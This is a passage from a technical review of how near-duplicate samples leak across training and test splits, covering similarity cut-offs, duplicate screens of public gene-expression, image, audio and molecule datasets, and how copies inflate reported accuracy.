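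Yang also replaced the embedding model. Applied to a pool of 14,294 training problems and 500 test problems, mxbai-embed-large and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large gave these numbers of flagged training problems:

| Cosine cut-off | mxbai-embed-large | text-embedding-3-large |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 763 | 514 |
| 0.87 | 631 | 512 |
| 0.90 | 551 | 511 |
| 0.95 | 520 | 506 |

Raising the cut-off from 0.85 to 0.95 changes the number of flagged problems by eight with the OpenAI model and by 243 with mxbai. Every problem that the OpenAI model flagged was also on the mxbai list, and Yang concludes that mxbai cannot have missed anything the OpenAI model would have found. This only holds if both use the same cut-off. The OpenAI model may give lower cosine similarities, in which case a fair comparison would lower its cut-off until it flagged 763 problems, as mxbai did. The two lists could then differ,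 since the models' rankings of the training problems have a correlation of 0.78.

### Gene-expression samples with a known match

A threshold sweep shows how the number of flagged pairs changes, but only tests on pairs already known to be duplicates or distinct can show which number is closest to the true number of duplicates. Similarity alone is not enough to tell whether a pair is a duplicate. *Benchmarks for measurement of duplicate detection methods in nucleotide databases*, which covers DNA sequence records, warns that a simple similarity threshold produces many false positives and false negatives, because distinct records can be very similar and duplicates can differ a lot.

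Cancer data are useful test cases because laboratories often reuse stored tumours. Waldron and colleagues (2016) introduced doppelgangR in *The Doppelgänger Effect*. The program searches gene-expression databases for tumours that appear more than once. They screened ovarian, breast, bladder and colorectal cancer data and found probable duplicates in more than half of the studies.

The program has no fixed cut-off. For each pair of studies, it works as follows:

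1. Adjust each gene so that its average and spread match across the two studies, using a batch-correction method called ComBat.
2. Compute the Pearson correlation r between every sample in one study and every sample in the other.
3. Transform each correlation to atanh r = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)).
4. Fit a smooth curve to the distribution of transformed values.
5. Flag the pairs so far out in the upper tail that the curve predicts only half a pair there in the whole comparison.

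The transformation in step 3 spreads out the similarity scores crowded near 1, which makes true duplicates easier to distinguish from other similar pairs. The gap between 0.95 and 0.99 becomes 0.81, and the much smaller gap between 0.99 and 0.999 becomes 1.15.

Suppose one study has 100 samples and another has 200, which gives 20,000 pairs, and unrelated pairs have a typical correlation of 0.80, or 1.10 after the transformation, with an SD of 0.15. If the curve is a normal distribution, we expect half a pair in 20,000 to lie more than 4.06 SDs above the average. That point is 1.71 on the transformed scale, so the cut-off is a correlation of 0.94. With a hundred times as many pairs, it would be 0.95. The cut-off adapts to how similar tumours of that type usually are and to the number of comparisons, but it also depends on the shape of the curve in the far tail, where there are almost no unrelated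 pairs to check it against.

Bioconductor, which distributes the program, describes the default of half a chance pair as reasonable but arbitrary and warns that it often misses some duplicates. The analysis code in Bioconductor's *doppelgangR vignette* uses 10 for two breast cancer studies, and 3 and then 40 for two collections of cancer cell lines. Allowing 40 chance pairs gives the analyst a longer list to check by other means.

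Two ovarian cancer studies by one Japanese group share some sample numbers, so some of the true duplicates are known. doppelgangR flagged 43 pairs with ComBat and only 4 without it. Systematic differences between the studies may explain the gap. In the previous section's gene-expression model, 1 minus the Pearson correlation was 26 times as large for unrelated samples as for replicates. If the second study also shifts every gene by a random amount with an SD of 0.5, this ratio drops to about 2 (0.51 against 0.26). Replicates then no longer stand out enough from unrelated samples, and no cut-off on those scores would restore the original separation.

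The vignette checks accuracy by matching each sample in the larger study to the most highly correlated sample in the smaller one. The code counts a match as true if the sample names are the same after all non-digit characters are removed, then measures how well the correlation separates true matches from false ones. This tests whether the program ranks pairs correctly, but it does not show how many of the true pairs the default cut-off finds.

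A harder test uses ovarian tumours from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a US project that measured many of the same patients with both microarrays and RNA sequencing, so each of those patients has a known match on the other technology. The code repeats this test after removing samples that it labels as mix-ups, so even the reference labels contained errors. If a laboratory has swapped two tubes, a correct program will appear to make mistakes. Bioconductor describes the program as effective across different microarray types and for microarrays compared with log-transformed RNA sequencing, but only for cancers whose profiles are "sufficiently distinct". In tissue where two people's samples look almost as alike as two measurements of one sample, no cut-off cleanly separates duplicates from non-duplicates.

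In *Correcting for intra-experiment variation in Illumina BeadChip data is necessary*, a laboratory measured 63 breast tumours twice. The two measurements usually had a correlation above 0.98, but the correlation was lower for samples on certain pairs of chips. A cut-off of 0.98 would therefore miss some true replicates because of the chips they were run on.

In *Cleaning the Medicago Microarray Database to Improve Gene Function Analysis*, analysts of plant data used 0.9 as the lowest acceptable correlation between replicates, not as a cutoff for flagging duplicates. They noticed that some correlations agreed to six decimal places and found that twelve expression profiles were in two different studies. An exact duplicate has the same correlation as its original with every other record, so matching correlations can reveal it without a threshold.

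When two samples are similar but not identical, the most direct evidence of whether they are duplicates comes from the specimen. *Controlling technical variation amongst 6693 patient microarrays of the randomized MINDACT trial* describes how analysts of this breast cancer trial looked for samples that the laboratory had processed twice. They correlated all pairs of arrays, about 22 million, using 4,703 measurements per array. A high correlation could mean that one tumour had been measured twice or that two tumours had very similar profiles, so the analysts processed leftover RNA from a selection of samples again and compared the results with the originals. Few users of public data can do this because they have only the files.

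### Planted copies in MRI slices

When nobody knows which records are duplicates, an analyst can create known ones. Deo and colleagues did this to test their memorisation index, which is designed to detect image generators that reproduce their training data but also works as a duplicate screen. They took 500 slices from each of three MRI collections (brain, knee and spine), divided them into training and test sets, and replaced 5%, 15%, 30% or 45% of the test slices with copies of training slices. Some copies were exact, and others had added noise, altered brightness, a small rotation or a flip.

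The index compares slices at three depths of a network trained on MRI scans and combines the three scores with a geometric mean. A pair therefore scores high only if the slices are alike in both fine texture and overall anatomy. The results below are AUCs, in this case the probability that a planted copy scores as more of a duplicate than a clean slice does:

| Change made to the copy | Mean AUC | Lowest AUC |
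|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Noise or altered brightness | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Rotation by 3 degrees | 0.871 | 0.805 |
| Rotation by 5 degrees | 0.758 | 0.711 |
| Horizontal flip | 0.733 | 0.626 |
| Vertical flip | 0.727 | 0.635 |

Tilting an image 256 pixels wide by three degrees moves the anatomy near its edge by almost seven pixels. After a tilt of five degrees, a clean slice ranks above a true copy in about a quarter of comparisons. Choosing a better threshold cannot fix this, because AUC covers all possible thresholds.

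Calibration against a background cannot fix this either, because it rescales every score within a dataset in the same way, which leaves the order of the slices unchanged. It does make scores roughly comparable across datasets. Averaged over the planted shares, the index varied across the three collections by 7% of its mean, compared with 40% for an older measure, the CT score.

On this basis they propose a single cut-off of 0.68 for all datasets, using the bounded version of their index, which runs from −1 for a copy to +1 for a novel slice. Clean slices averaged 0.700 in the brain data, 0.710 in the knee data and 0.735 in the spine data. Because individual slices scatter around these averages, a cut-off so close to the brain average could flag a good many clean brain slices, and the paper gives no count of such errors.

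The test was also small. With 500 slices per collection, there are at most 62,500 test-training pairs, so a perfect AUC cannot rule out false matches that occur once in a million pairs. The share of planted copies strongly affects the proportion of flags that are correct, but it has less effect on AUC, which compares copies with clean slices one pair at a time. Deo and colleagues report that their method is least sensitive to rotated and flipped copies when only 5% of the test set is duplicated. They suggest pooling the features of each slice over several rotations and positions before the search.

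### Three ways to choose the cut-off

The commonest method is to pick a number and explain why it sounds strict. Yurdakul, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *BloodContourNet*, compared 126 test images of blood smears with 882 training images in three ways. They would have flagged a test image if it met any one of these conditions:

- The 64-bit perceptual hashes differed in at most 5 bits.
- The cosine of the image features from ResNet-50, a network trained on everyday photographs, was at least 0.97.
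- The structural similarity index, which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, was at least 0.90.

No image met any of them. The highest cosine was 0.91 and the highest structural similarity 0.78.

They describe these thresholds as conservative, chosen so that the screen would flag too much rather than too little, but a high similarity threshold errs toward flagging too little. They justify 0.97 by saying that features of microscope images from the same source are already strongly correlated, yet the average test image had a cosine of only 0.62 with its closest training image. On data this spread out, a true near-duplicate with some cropping or a change of stain might well score 0.91. This could be tested by inspecting the pair that scored 0.91, or by planting altered copies and measuring their scores. As it stands, the screen is good evidence against re-saved copies but weak evidence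 against less exact duplicates.

#### A quantile within one corpus, then inspection

Xu and colleagues set their cut-off at the 1st percentile of nearest-neighbour distances within their corpus of medical figures. They estimated it from a sample of 5,000 figures, separately for two image models from the SigLIP family. The cut-off was a cosine distance of 0.0180 (cosine similarity 0.982) for the smaller model and 0.0154 (0.985) for the larger.

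The two thresholds are similar and were set by the same rule, but they gave different results. In the SLAKE-En benchmark, the smaller model flagged 19 distinct images (19.8%) and the larger model flagged 4 (4.2%). In VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark used as the clean comparison, the smaller model flagged 22 of 451 examples (4.9%) and the larger model flagged 4 (0.9%). A nominal rate of 1% for medical figures in general was thus nearly 5% for radiology images under the smaller model. Neither model flagged any of 2,000 paintings, but paintings are an easy control because the screen's false matches come from chest X-rays.

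Xu and colleagues also varied the quantile from 0.1% to 10%. At every setting, SLAKE-En had a flag rate one to two orders of magnitude above that of PathVQA, a benchmark of pathology images. The sweep shows that SLAKE-En resembles the corpus more than PathVQA does, whatever the cut-off, but it cannot show whether leakage is the reason. Inspection had found at most one true duplicate among the 20 flagged images, and some figures were each the nearest neighbour of two different test images, which would be odd for a true copy.

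A quantile also fixes the number of flags in the reference corpus in advance. With a 1% quantile, 1% of the figures will fall beyond the cut-off even if the corpus has no duplicates. If 5% of the figures have a true copy in the corpus, the cut-off will fall among the copies and the screen will miss the noisier ones. The quantile works best for producing a short list for a person to inspect, which is how Xu and colleagues eventually used it.

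#### The highest correlation between a case and a control

Class labels offer another source for the cut-off. A patient with a disease and a healthy control are different people, so the correlation between their samples shows how alike two distinct specimens can be. Wang and colleagues turned this into a rule, which *Detecting and mitigating doppelgänger bias in microbiome data* applies to microbial samples:

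1. Compute the Pearson correlation of every pair of samples.
2. Find the highest correlation between any case and any control, and use it as the cut-off.
3. Flag every case–case or control–control pair above it.

The rule has the advantage of taking its cut-off from the hardest negative examples in the data instead of using an arbitrary number. It found pairs in microbiome datasets of 44 to 1,041 samples. Wang and colleagues' software, *doppelgangerIdentifier*, applies the rule to samples from different batches and also takes batch and patient labels. The software's stated aim is to find pairs that may inflate a model's accuracy, even if they are not copies.

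The rule can flag only pairs with the same label. If one laboratory records a tumour as a case and another deposits the same measurements as a control, the rule misses the pair. The pair's correlation of nearly 1 also becomes the cut-off, so the rule then finds no duplicates at all. Studies that take diseased and healthy tissue from the same patient face a milder form of this problem, because those samples share a genome, which raises the cut-off.

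The cut-off also rises with sample size, because the maximum of a larger set of values tends to be higher. In the earlier illustration, the transformed correlations average 1.10 with an SD of 0.15. With 20 cases and 20 controls there are 400 case–control pairs, and the highest correlation among them is typically about 0.91. With 500 of each there are 250,000 pairs, and the highest is about 0.94. A pair of replicates with a correlation of 0.93 would be flagged as a duplicate in the small study but not in the large one. Some rise is reasonable, because more pairs offer more chances of a false match, and doppelgangR's cut-off rises for the same reason. But here a single unusual pair sets the cut-off, and counts of duplicates from studies of different sizes are not comparable.

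The rule also flags pairs when a dataset has no duplicates. Suppose the disease also has no effect on the measurements, so that same-label pairs and case–control pairs have the same distribution of similarity. With 100 cases and 100 controls, such a dataset has 9,900 same-label pairs and 10,000 case–control pairs. If the pairs are independent, each same-label pair has a 1 in 10,001 chance of being more similar than every case–control pair, which gives about one false flag on average. With 180 cases and 20 controls, the average is 4.5 because same-label pairs far outnumber case–control pairs.

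A disease with a real effect makes this worse, because two patients with the same disease resemble each other more than either resembles a healthy control. The stronger the effect, the more such pairs exceed the cut-off, and deleting them would remove some of the signal the model is supposed to learn. Batch correction adds another source of error. The software uses ComBat, which can remove part of the disease signal along with the batch effect if one batch is mostly cases and the other mostly controls.

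### Thresholds in use and why they do not transfer

People use the same cut-off in different ways. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) generated new versions of school mathematics questions and discarded any whose word-count vector had a cosine above 0.85 with the original's. If a question has 40 words, all different, and a new version replaces three of them with new words, the cosine is 37/40, or 0.925, so the new version is discarded. The filter keeps versions that put the same calculation in a different story.

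| Cut-off | Source | What the vectors contain | Role and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Singh and colleagues | Word counts of a mathematics question | Discards new versions too close to the original |
| 0.85 | Yang | Text embedding of a physics problem | Selects pairs for a judge, which confirmed 134 of 4,846 in SciInstruct |
| 0.86 | *Institutional Books* | Representation of a book illustration | Links repeated pictures into groups |
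| 0.95 | *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* | Pixels of a brain-slice thumbnail, less their mean | Second test for pairs that pass a hash comparison |
| 0.97 | Yurdakul and colleagues | ResNet-50 features of a blood smear | Flagged nothing, with a highest score of 0.91 |
| 0.982 and 0.985 | Xu and colleagues | Embeddings from two SigLIP models | Flagged 20 images, of which at most one was a duplicate |
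| 0.995 | Korkmaz (bioLeak) | A sample's own measurements, uncentred by default | Default for reporting duplicates |

A cut-off from one row can be useless on another row's data. The 0.97 cut-off flagged no blood smears but would flag at least 97.7% of the test slices in the brain-scan audit. All 134 close duplicates that Yang's judge confirmed had cosines below 0.99, so bioLeak's default of 0.995 would find none of them. Reaching Singh and colleagues' 0.85 takes a large overlap in wording, whereas a shared topic is often enough to reach Yang's 0.85.

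The representation explains most of this, because it determines how similar all the vectors are to begin with and which kinds of change move them. Pixel vectors of centred brain slices are nearly parallel even when the slices are not duplicates. The network behind the memorisation index hardly responds to noise but responds strongly to a tilt of five degrees, so a cut-off tuned on noisy copies will miss tilted ones. The make-up of the data also matters, even when the representation is fixed. Across Yang's three training pools, the share of flags that were correct ranged from none to all.

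The remaining difference is what happens to a pair after the screen flags it. Singh and colleagues can discard a good question because their method generates more, but an analyst who deletes patients from a small clinical dataset loses data that is hard to replace. Yang's loose cut-off worked because a judge read every flagged pair. Anyone who used it on SciInstruct without the judge would report about 35 topic matches for each real duplicate.

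## Screens of public datasets: how much repeats, and how it crosses grouped splits

Researchers who screened public datasets have found four situations in which a copy and its original carry different group labels, so that a group-aware split can separate them:

- The group label is missing or names the wrong unit.
- A laboratory deposits the same sample again under a new study number.
- A dataset's makers add altered copies, such as rotated images, before they release it.
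- Two items that are almost the same, such as two related drug molecules, have different identifiers from the start.

The screens count different things (pairs, files or test samples), so their percentages are not directly comparable.

### Infant cries: file names as group labels

Models that classify why a baby is crying are trained on a few small public collections of recordings. In *How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?*, Wu (2026) searched such collections for copies before testing four pretrained audio models and a set of hand-designed sound features on them. Wu compared file hashes and file names across four collections and deleted 1,247 files. The Baby Crying Sound Dataset lost 781 of its 988 files. Its recordings labelled "hungry" were byte-for-byte identical to those in donateacry, a crowdsourced collection.

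Wu then divided the remaining 1,496 clips into training, validation and test sets, keeping each group within one set. However, the groups came from file names, which recorded different information in each collection. Only 46 clips remained in a fourth collection, too few for the main comparison.

| Collection | What the group label named | Test clips | Test clips Wu later removed as suspect | Pairs that the waveforms confirmed |
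|---|---|---|---|---|
| donateacry | The uploader's device | 78 | 8 | 0 |
| Baby Crying Sound Dataset | The clip itself | 30 | 13 | 5 |
| CryClass | The clip, merged with known re-exports | 120 | 44 | 13 |

In the Baby Crying Sound Dataset, the 207 remaining clips formed 207 groups, so the group-aware split was no different from a random one.

Within each collection, Wu compared test clips with training clips in four ways:

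1. A hash of each file gave no matches.
2. A 64-bit fingerprint of the sound, allowing one bit of difference, matched 62 pairs.
3. Embeddings from one of the audio models matched 9 pairs with a cosine above 0.995.
4. For the pairs flagged in steps 2 and 3, Wu slid one waveform along the other and looked for an offset at which they agreed. This confirmed 18 pairs.

Five of the 18 pairs were overlapping cuts from one long recording of a laugh, shifted by one or two seconds. The other 13 were clips that somebody had exported a second time, with matching waveforms but different file hashes.

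A label naming the original recording would have kept the laughs together. In CryClass, Wu's rule already merged re-exports that could be recognized by their file names. The 13 pairs could not, so grouping them required a label computed from the sound. A perfect recording label would still not keep two recordings of the same baby together. That would require an infant identifier, which none of the collections provides, and Wu does not rule out further leakage of this kind.

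To see whether the copies affected the scores, Wu removed the 65 suspect test clips and recomputed macro-F1 for the five methods on the three collections. The task was to tell cries of pain or discomfort from all others. Of the fifteen scores, nine fell, four rose and two stayed the same, and the average fell by about 0.015. The largest fall, from 0.521 to 0.449, was on donateacry, where comparing waveforms had confirmed no copies. That test set is so small that removing eight clips can move the score that much by changing which cases remain.

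CryClass is more informative because it had the most confirmed copies. Three methods lost 0.029, 0.046 and 0.053 on it, while the other two gained 0.002 and 0.015. Wu concludes that the scores were not systematically inflated. That is a fair reading of the whole table, although the CryClass results also fit a small inflation in only some models.

Copies also appeared across collections. Wu found 157 pairs between donateacry and CryClass with a cosine above 0.98. The 15 pairs above 0.99 matched one to one, and a check with a second model confirmed that they were re-encoded or trimmed donateacry clips inside CryClass. Wu then deleted all 312 clips involved in suspicious pairs between collections, which should have lowered the scores of models trained on CryClass and tested on donateacry if the copies had inflated them. All three recomputed scores rose instead, one of them from 0.623 to 0.821.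 The deletion also changed the mix of cases on both sides, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of the copies.

### Gene-expression samples under several study numbers

The Gene Expression Omnibus (GEO) is the largest public archive of gene-activity data, with about 5 million entries according to *How far are we from the era of big data in transcriptomics?*. A laboratory that reuses old samples in a new study often deposits them again under a new study number and usually new sample numbers.

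The curators of Bgee, a database that compares gene activity across animal species, discovered duplicate data when they noticed that many microarray chips had identical quality scores. A chip measures the activity of thousands of genes in one sample, so two chips should almost never agree exactly. In *Uncovering hidden duplicated content in public transcriptomics data*, Rosikiewicz, Comte and colleagues (2013) checked 15,988 chips from 1,285 experiments by program and then by hand. They found 2,173 chips (13.6%) that were identical to at least one other.

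These chips formed 1,065 groups of two to four copies, and in 1,061 of those groups the copies belonged to different experiments. Leave-one-study-out validation on these data would therefore put copies from those 1,061 groups on both sides of a split.

Most of this reuse was probably deliberate, because healthy controls are expensive to collect. Five experiments on septic shock in children shared blood samples from healthy individuals, and fifteen of these samples appeared in four experiments each. A study of muscular dystrophy used all 120 samples from an earlier study of healthy muscle as its controls. Some copies were mistakes, such as one mouse measurement deposited as two replicates. The copies shared a sample number in only 55 of the 1,065 groups, so searching by the archive's own identifiers would have missed about 95% of the groups.

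Rosikiewicz and colleagues suggest that 13.6% may be an upper bound for the archives as a whole, because Bgee collects only healthy, untreated samples, which are the likeliest to serve as controls again. But researchers also reuse tumour samples. Sheng, Shyr and Chen (2014), in *DupChecker*, compared the raw files of three colon cancer studies by hash and counted the samples with an identical file in one of the other two:

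| GEO study | Samples | Samples with a copy in another study | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSE13067 | 74 | 64 | 86% |
| GSE14333 | 290 | 231 | 80% |
| GSE17538 | 244 | 167 | 68% |

The last column shows the overlap rate that a leave-one-study-out test on these three studies would have. When GSE13067 is the test set, only 10 of its 74 samples are new to the model. Grouping samples by depositing laboratory would not have solved the problem, because one Australian laboratory contributed the first two studies but the third came from an institute in the United States.

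These three studies show how bad the overlap can get, but they are not a random sample of the archive. Sheng and colleagues also screened 24 breast cancer datasets with 5,203 files and found that 696 (13%) held only 348 distinct measurements. That is close to the Bgee figure, although these data come from tumours instead of healthy tissue. The correlation-based screen by Waldron and colleagues found probable duplicates in more than half of its cancer studies, but it counted studies instead of samples, and one shared sample is enough to mark a study.

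#### Where the reuse concentrates

The largest of these screens, *BioDataome* (Lakiotaki, Vorniotakis and colleagues, 2018), covers about 260,000 samples in some 5,600 datasets. It processed all data of one type in the same way, compared every pair of datasets and linked any two that shared at least one sample. For the most widely used human chip, the largest group of connected datasets consists of lung disease studies, mostly on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Sample reuse was similar for other human expression chips, lower for DNA methylation chips, and much lower for mice. Lakiotaki and colleagues suggest that mouse samples are reused less because they are cheap enough to make afresh.

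They found no shared samples among their RNA-sequencing datasets, of which 233 had at least 40 samples. The Bgee curators had also found none, but they had only 39 sequencing runs at the time and expected the problem to appear as the data grew. Sequencing was newer, so there had been less time to reuse old controls. The comparison would miss a tissue sample that a laboratory sequenced twice, because the two sets of counts would differ.

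Plant archives have the same problem. The twelve repeated profiles that *Cleaning the Medicago Microarray Database to Improve Gene Function Analysis* found through matching correlations are in two GEO studies, GSE34155 and GSE34617. One profile is called a control root in one study and a "hairy root" in the other, so the match can't be found from study numbers or sample names. *Identification of gene expression logical invariants in Arabidopsis* reports 85 duplicated entries in GSE69995, a carefully annotated collection that other researchers had assembled from earlier studies. Anyone who pools this collection with the studies it came from will also have many samples twice.

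#### Labels that would have caught the copies

One label that would work is an identifier computed from the measurement data instead of the file, because identical measurements are often stored in files that differ. Hashes of the complete files missed a third of the duplicated raw files in the Bgee data, probably because different software had written them. They also missed most of the duplicated processed files, since the archive seems to write the sample number into each file's header. Rosikiewicz and colleagues caught these cases with an identifier that combined summary numbers from each chip, such as the share of genes it detected. The hash counts from Sheng and colleagues are therefore lower bounds.

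The other option is to merge studies that share samples and keep each merged set on one side of the split. This is safe but limits how the data can be split, because overlaps form chains that link studies with no samples in common. One of the five septic shock experiments, for example, shares samples with only one of the others, and a network as large as the lung disease one could force a large part of the data onto one side. Deleting the extra copies first and then splitting by study is usually less restrictive. Bgee lost about 7% of its chips by keeping one from each group.

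### Leaf and skin images: altered copies made before release

Developers often train image models on altered versions of their pictures, such as rotated, mirrored or recoloured ones. This is harmless if they split the originals first and alter only the training images. But some public datasets already contain the altered versions, so a random split puts versions of the same picture in both the training and test sets.

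Cai, Farhana and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-crop generalization in multi-species leaf disease recognition*, trained a model on 28,027 tomato, grape and apple leaf images from a public collection of this kind. Its accuracy was so high, with 3 errors in 5,586 test images, that they checked the split for copies. Three methods gave very different counts of test images with a match in training:

| Method | Test images with a match | Share of the test set |
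|---|---|---|
| Identical files | 5 | 0.09% |
| Perceptual hashes that differ in at most 8 of 64 bits | 1,003 | 18% |
| Same source picture, according to the file name | about 3,770 | 67–68% |

The file names showed which source picture each image came from, because altered copies kept the original's name and added an ending for the alteration, such as a 90-degree turn or a mirror image. The perceptual hash misses many of these copies because a quarter-turn moves the light and dark areas. Even if all 1,003 hash matches were true copies, the hash would have found only about 27% of the test images that shared a source picture with training. Cai and colleagues treat the hash count as descriptive, not as a limit on leakage.

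The hash flagged 5,333 matching pairs inside the training data (64%), 2,529 between the training and test sets (31%) and 428 inside the test set (5%). These shares are close to the 64%, 32% and 4% expected on average from a random 80:20 split that ignores copies.

The name of the source picture identifies these copies. Cai and colleagues grouped the images by that name, drew five new partitions and retrained the model on each. Mean accuracy was 99.93%, with 19 errors in 27,937 test images, compared with 99.95% on the original split. The difference is smaller than the SD across the five partitions, which was 0.05 percentage points. In this case, a test set in which two-thirds of the images had a closely related image in training gave almost the same score as one with none.

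The task was probably too easy for copies to matter. The standard network, before any additions, already reached 99.87% on the regrouped data, so memorised pictures could add at most 0.13 points. The result is weak evidence about harder tasks, where a model has more to gain from recognising a picture. Grouping by source name can also leave two separate photographs of one leaf on opposite sides of the split, because their source names differ.

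The second case is a collection of skin photographs for recognising mpox, a viral disease that causes a rash. Aboshosha, Ul Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *AI-driven diagnosis of mpox using deep learning models*, merged two versions of a public dataset, both of which include altered copies of the photographs. They built their five folds from the 876 originals and used the altered copies only for training. A perceptual hash with a cut-off of 10 bits then flagged 95 pairs among the originals, more than 80 of them with identical hashes. Nearly all were the same photograph in both versions under different file names. The first version has 228 originals, so roughly 40% of them recur in the second if each pair involves a different photograph.

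A random five-fold split would have separated about 76 of the 95 pairs. Aboshosha and colleagues report that their grouped split separated none, because both members of every pair fell in the same one of the 617 groups they derived from file names. This is hard to reconcile with the grouping rule as they describe it. The rule removes prefixes for the dataset version, endings such as "ORIGINAL" and numeric tags, but one of the flagged pairs is CWP_02 and CWP_31, and another is M01_04 and MKP_01_04. Stripping enough numbers to put the first pair in one group would also merge the whole disease class, which does not fit with a total of 617 groups. The claim is easy to test by looking up the group of each image in the 95 pairs.

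Grouping images by patient would be safest, but the public files do not include patient identifiers. Aboshosha and colleagues point out that the hash also cannot match photographs of one lesion taken from different angles. They reported 87% accuracy, well below many published results on mpox images. They list an earlier study that reported 93.19% on 770 original images and 98.91% on 8,689 images after alteration. Copies on both sides of the split could explain part of that rise, but so could the dataset being eleven times larger.

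### Drug molecules: near-identical items with separate identifiers

A copy is harder to define for molecules, because two compounds can differ by one atom and still be different substances with their own names and records. Therapeutics Data Commons, a public platform for drug data, runs 22 leaderboards for models that predict how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a drug, and whether the drug is toxic. All entries use the same split, which holds out 20% of the compounds by scaffold, the ring-based core of the molecule, so that molecules with the same core stay together.

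Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026), in *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, examined the top three entries on each leaderboard, ten distinct models in all. They tried to run each model, checked it for leakage and looked for signs that its developers had tuned it on the test set. Only three models passed every stage. They found direct or indirect leakage in MiniMol, GradientBoost and XGBoost.

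For the leakage check, they computed the Tanimoto similarity of every training molecule with every test molecule, using fingerprints that cover the surroundings of each atom up to three bonds away, and looked at the median and maximum. A maximum of 1 shows that at least one test molecule has the same fingerprint as a training molecule, but not how many do. Suppose that 400 of 500 test molecules have a copy among 2,000 training molecules. The copies make up only 400 of the million pairs, so they barely move the median, and the maximum is 1 whether there are 400 copies or one. They could have measured the overlap rate by counting the test molecules whose similarity to any training molecule exceeds a threshold.

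Two molecules with a Tanimoto similarity of 1 can still be different compounds. The fingerprints being compared usually ignore the difference between mirror-image forms of a molecule, and the two forms of a drug can act differently in the body. An apparent duplicate may therefore have a different correct answer.

MiniMol required a different comparison because its developers had first trained it on LargeMix, a general collection of molecules. Koleiev and colleagues compared LargeMix with the test molecules of all the leaderboards together. Before evaluating the model again, they followed its developers' advice and removed every test molecule from LargeMix. They also searched the chemical database PubChem for proteins that are linked to LargeMix compounds and affect how the body handles drugs. These links matter because a model can learn about a test molecule from measurements of a related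 property without seeing the test answer.

They kept the official splits because removing duplicates would have made their results incomparable with the published rankings, so their reproduced scores include the effect of any repeats inside those splits. In a separate experiment, they deliberately tuned their own models on the test sets, which raised both the scores and the ranks. Such tuning can inflate a score even when the data has no duplicates, so a suspiciously good result is weak evidence of them.

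Splitting by scaffold can separate near-identical molecules. Two molecules that differ by one atom in a ring have different scaffolds, so one can land in the training set and the other in the test set, even though most of the rest of their structure is the same. Clustering molecules by Tanimoto similarity and splitting by cluster would keep such pairs together. For pretrained models, no grouping within the benchmark is enough, because the pretraining data may also contain test molecules. Finding these overlaps requires a chemical structure identifier that works across the benchmark and the pretraining data, and even this removes only exact matches, not close relatives.

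### Missed copies, false matches and effects on scores

These screens can't count the copies that every method missed, but two methods that make independent mistakes allow an estimate. Suppose one method finds 600 copies, another finds 500, and 300 are on both lists. The first method found 300 of the second's 500, which suggests it finds 60% of all copies. The total would then be about 600/0.6 = 1,000. The two lists contain 800 different copies, so they would have missed about 200.

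For the raw files in the Bgee data, this method suggests that no duplicates were missed, because the summary-number identifier found every duplicate that the file hashes found. But the identifier and the hashes both look for copies of a single scan. Neither would detect a sample that a laboratory measured on two chips, and Rosikiewicz and colleagues state that their procedure does not detect technical replicates or try to. The estimate therefore covers only the kinds of copy that the identifier or the hashes can find.

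The screens also don't establish which flagged pairs are true copies. Wu cautiously removed every suspect test clip, although comparing waveforms had confirmed only 18 pairs, so many of the 65 may have been legitimate test cases. The Bgee curators checked for copies by comparing the chips' scan times to the second. Copied files always had the same scan time, but in one case so did two different chips.

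The number of copies also does not determine the effect on the score, because copies do not always carry the same label. Before deleting duplicates, Wu found 349 groups of identical recordings with conflicting labels in different collections, and 292 of these conflicts were over whether the baby was hungry. A model that memorised such a recording as "hungry" would get its copy wrong if the copy were labelled "discomfort" in the test set, so copies of this kind lower the score. A model that predicts tissue would be misled in the same way by a zebrafish sample in the Bgee data, which is described as a whole embryo in one study and as a brain in another.

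Copies can also be confined to one class. In the muscular dystrophy study, all 120 reused samples were healthy controls. If that study is the test set and the earlier one is in the training data, this reuse puts test controls in the training data but no test patients. The model could then get better at recognising the healthy samples without getting better at detecting the disease.

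## How repeated samples change a score: the arithmetic

To work out how far copies raise a score, an analyst needs the overlap rate d and two accuracies: C on the clean subset and D on the duplicated subset. In a test set of n samples, the model gets (1 − d)nC clean samples and dnD duplicated samples right. Dividing by n gives the reported accuracy:

S = (1 − d)C + dD

Suppose 10% of the test samples are duplicated (d = 0.10), and a model's accuracy is 70% on the clean samples (C = 0.70) and 95% on the duplicated ones (D = 0.95). Out of 1,000 test samples, the model gets 630 of the 900 clean ones and 95 of the 100 duplicated ones right, so its overall score is S = 0.725.

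This much is bookkeeping and holds for any model. Inflation is harder, because it compares S with a score that nobody has observed. Let C₀ and D₀ be the accuracies on the same two subsets if no test sample had a near-duplicate in training. Then

inflation = (1 − d)(C − C₀) + d(D − D₀)

Inflation can be measured if the subsets are equally hard, so D₀ = C₀, and if copies help only on the test items they duplicate, so C = C₀. Inflation then equals d(D − C), which is 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025 in the example, and the score without copies is C, or 0.70.

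Since D cannot exceed 1, the same assumptions give an upper limit on inflation of d(1 − S)/(1 − d), which can be calculated from S and d alone. In the example, the limit is 0.031. In the brain tumour data of *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, 35.6% of the test images have a verified near-duplicate in training. Even at that overlap, a reported accuracy of 0.95 could be inflated by at most 0.028, because it is already close to 1.

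*The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (Allamanis, 2018) uses a formula of the same form, but its d is the share of surplus copies in the whole dataset, which is not interchangeable with the overlap rate. For example, if every file occurs exactly twice and a random split puts 60% of the files in training, d is 50% and the overlap rate is about 60%.

False flags on otherwise ordinary samples don't change the estimate. Suppose the screen flags 20% of the test set and only half of the flags are real. The flagged samples then have an accuracy of 0.825, and the estimated inflation is still 0.20 × (0.825 − 0.70) = 0.025. Missed copies lower the estimate because they stay in the "clean" subset and raise its score. If the screen misses half of the copies, C appears to be 0.713 and the estimated inflation drops to 0.012.

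### When one subset is easier

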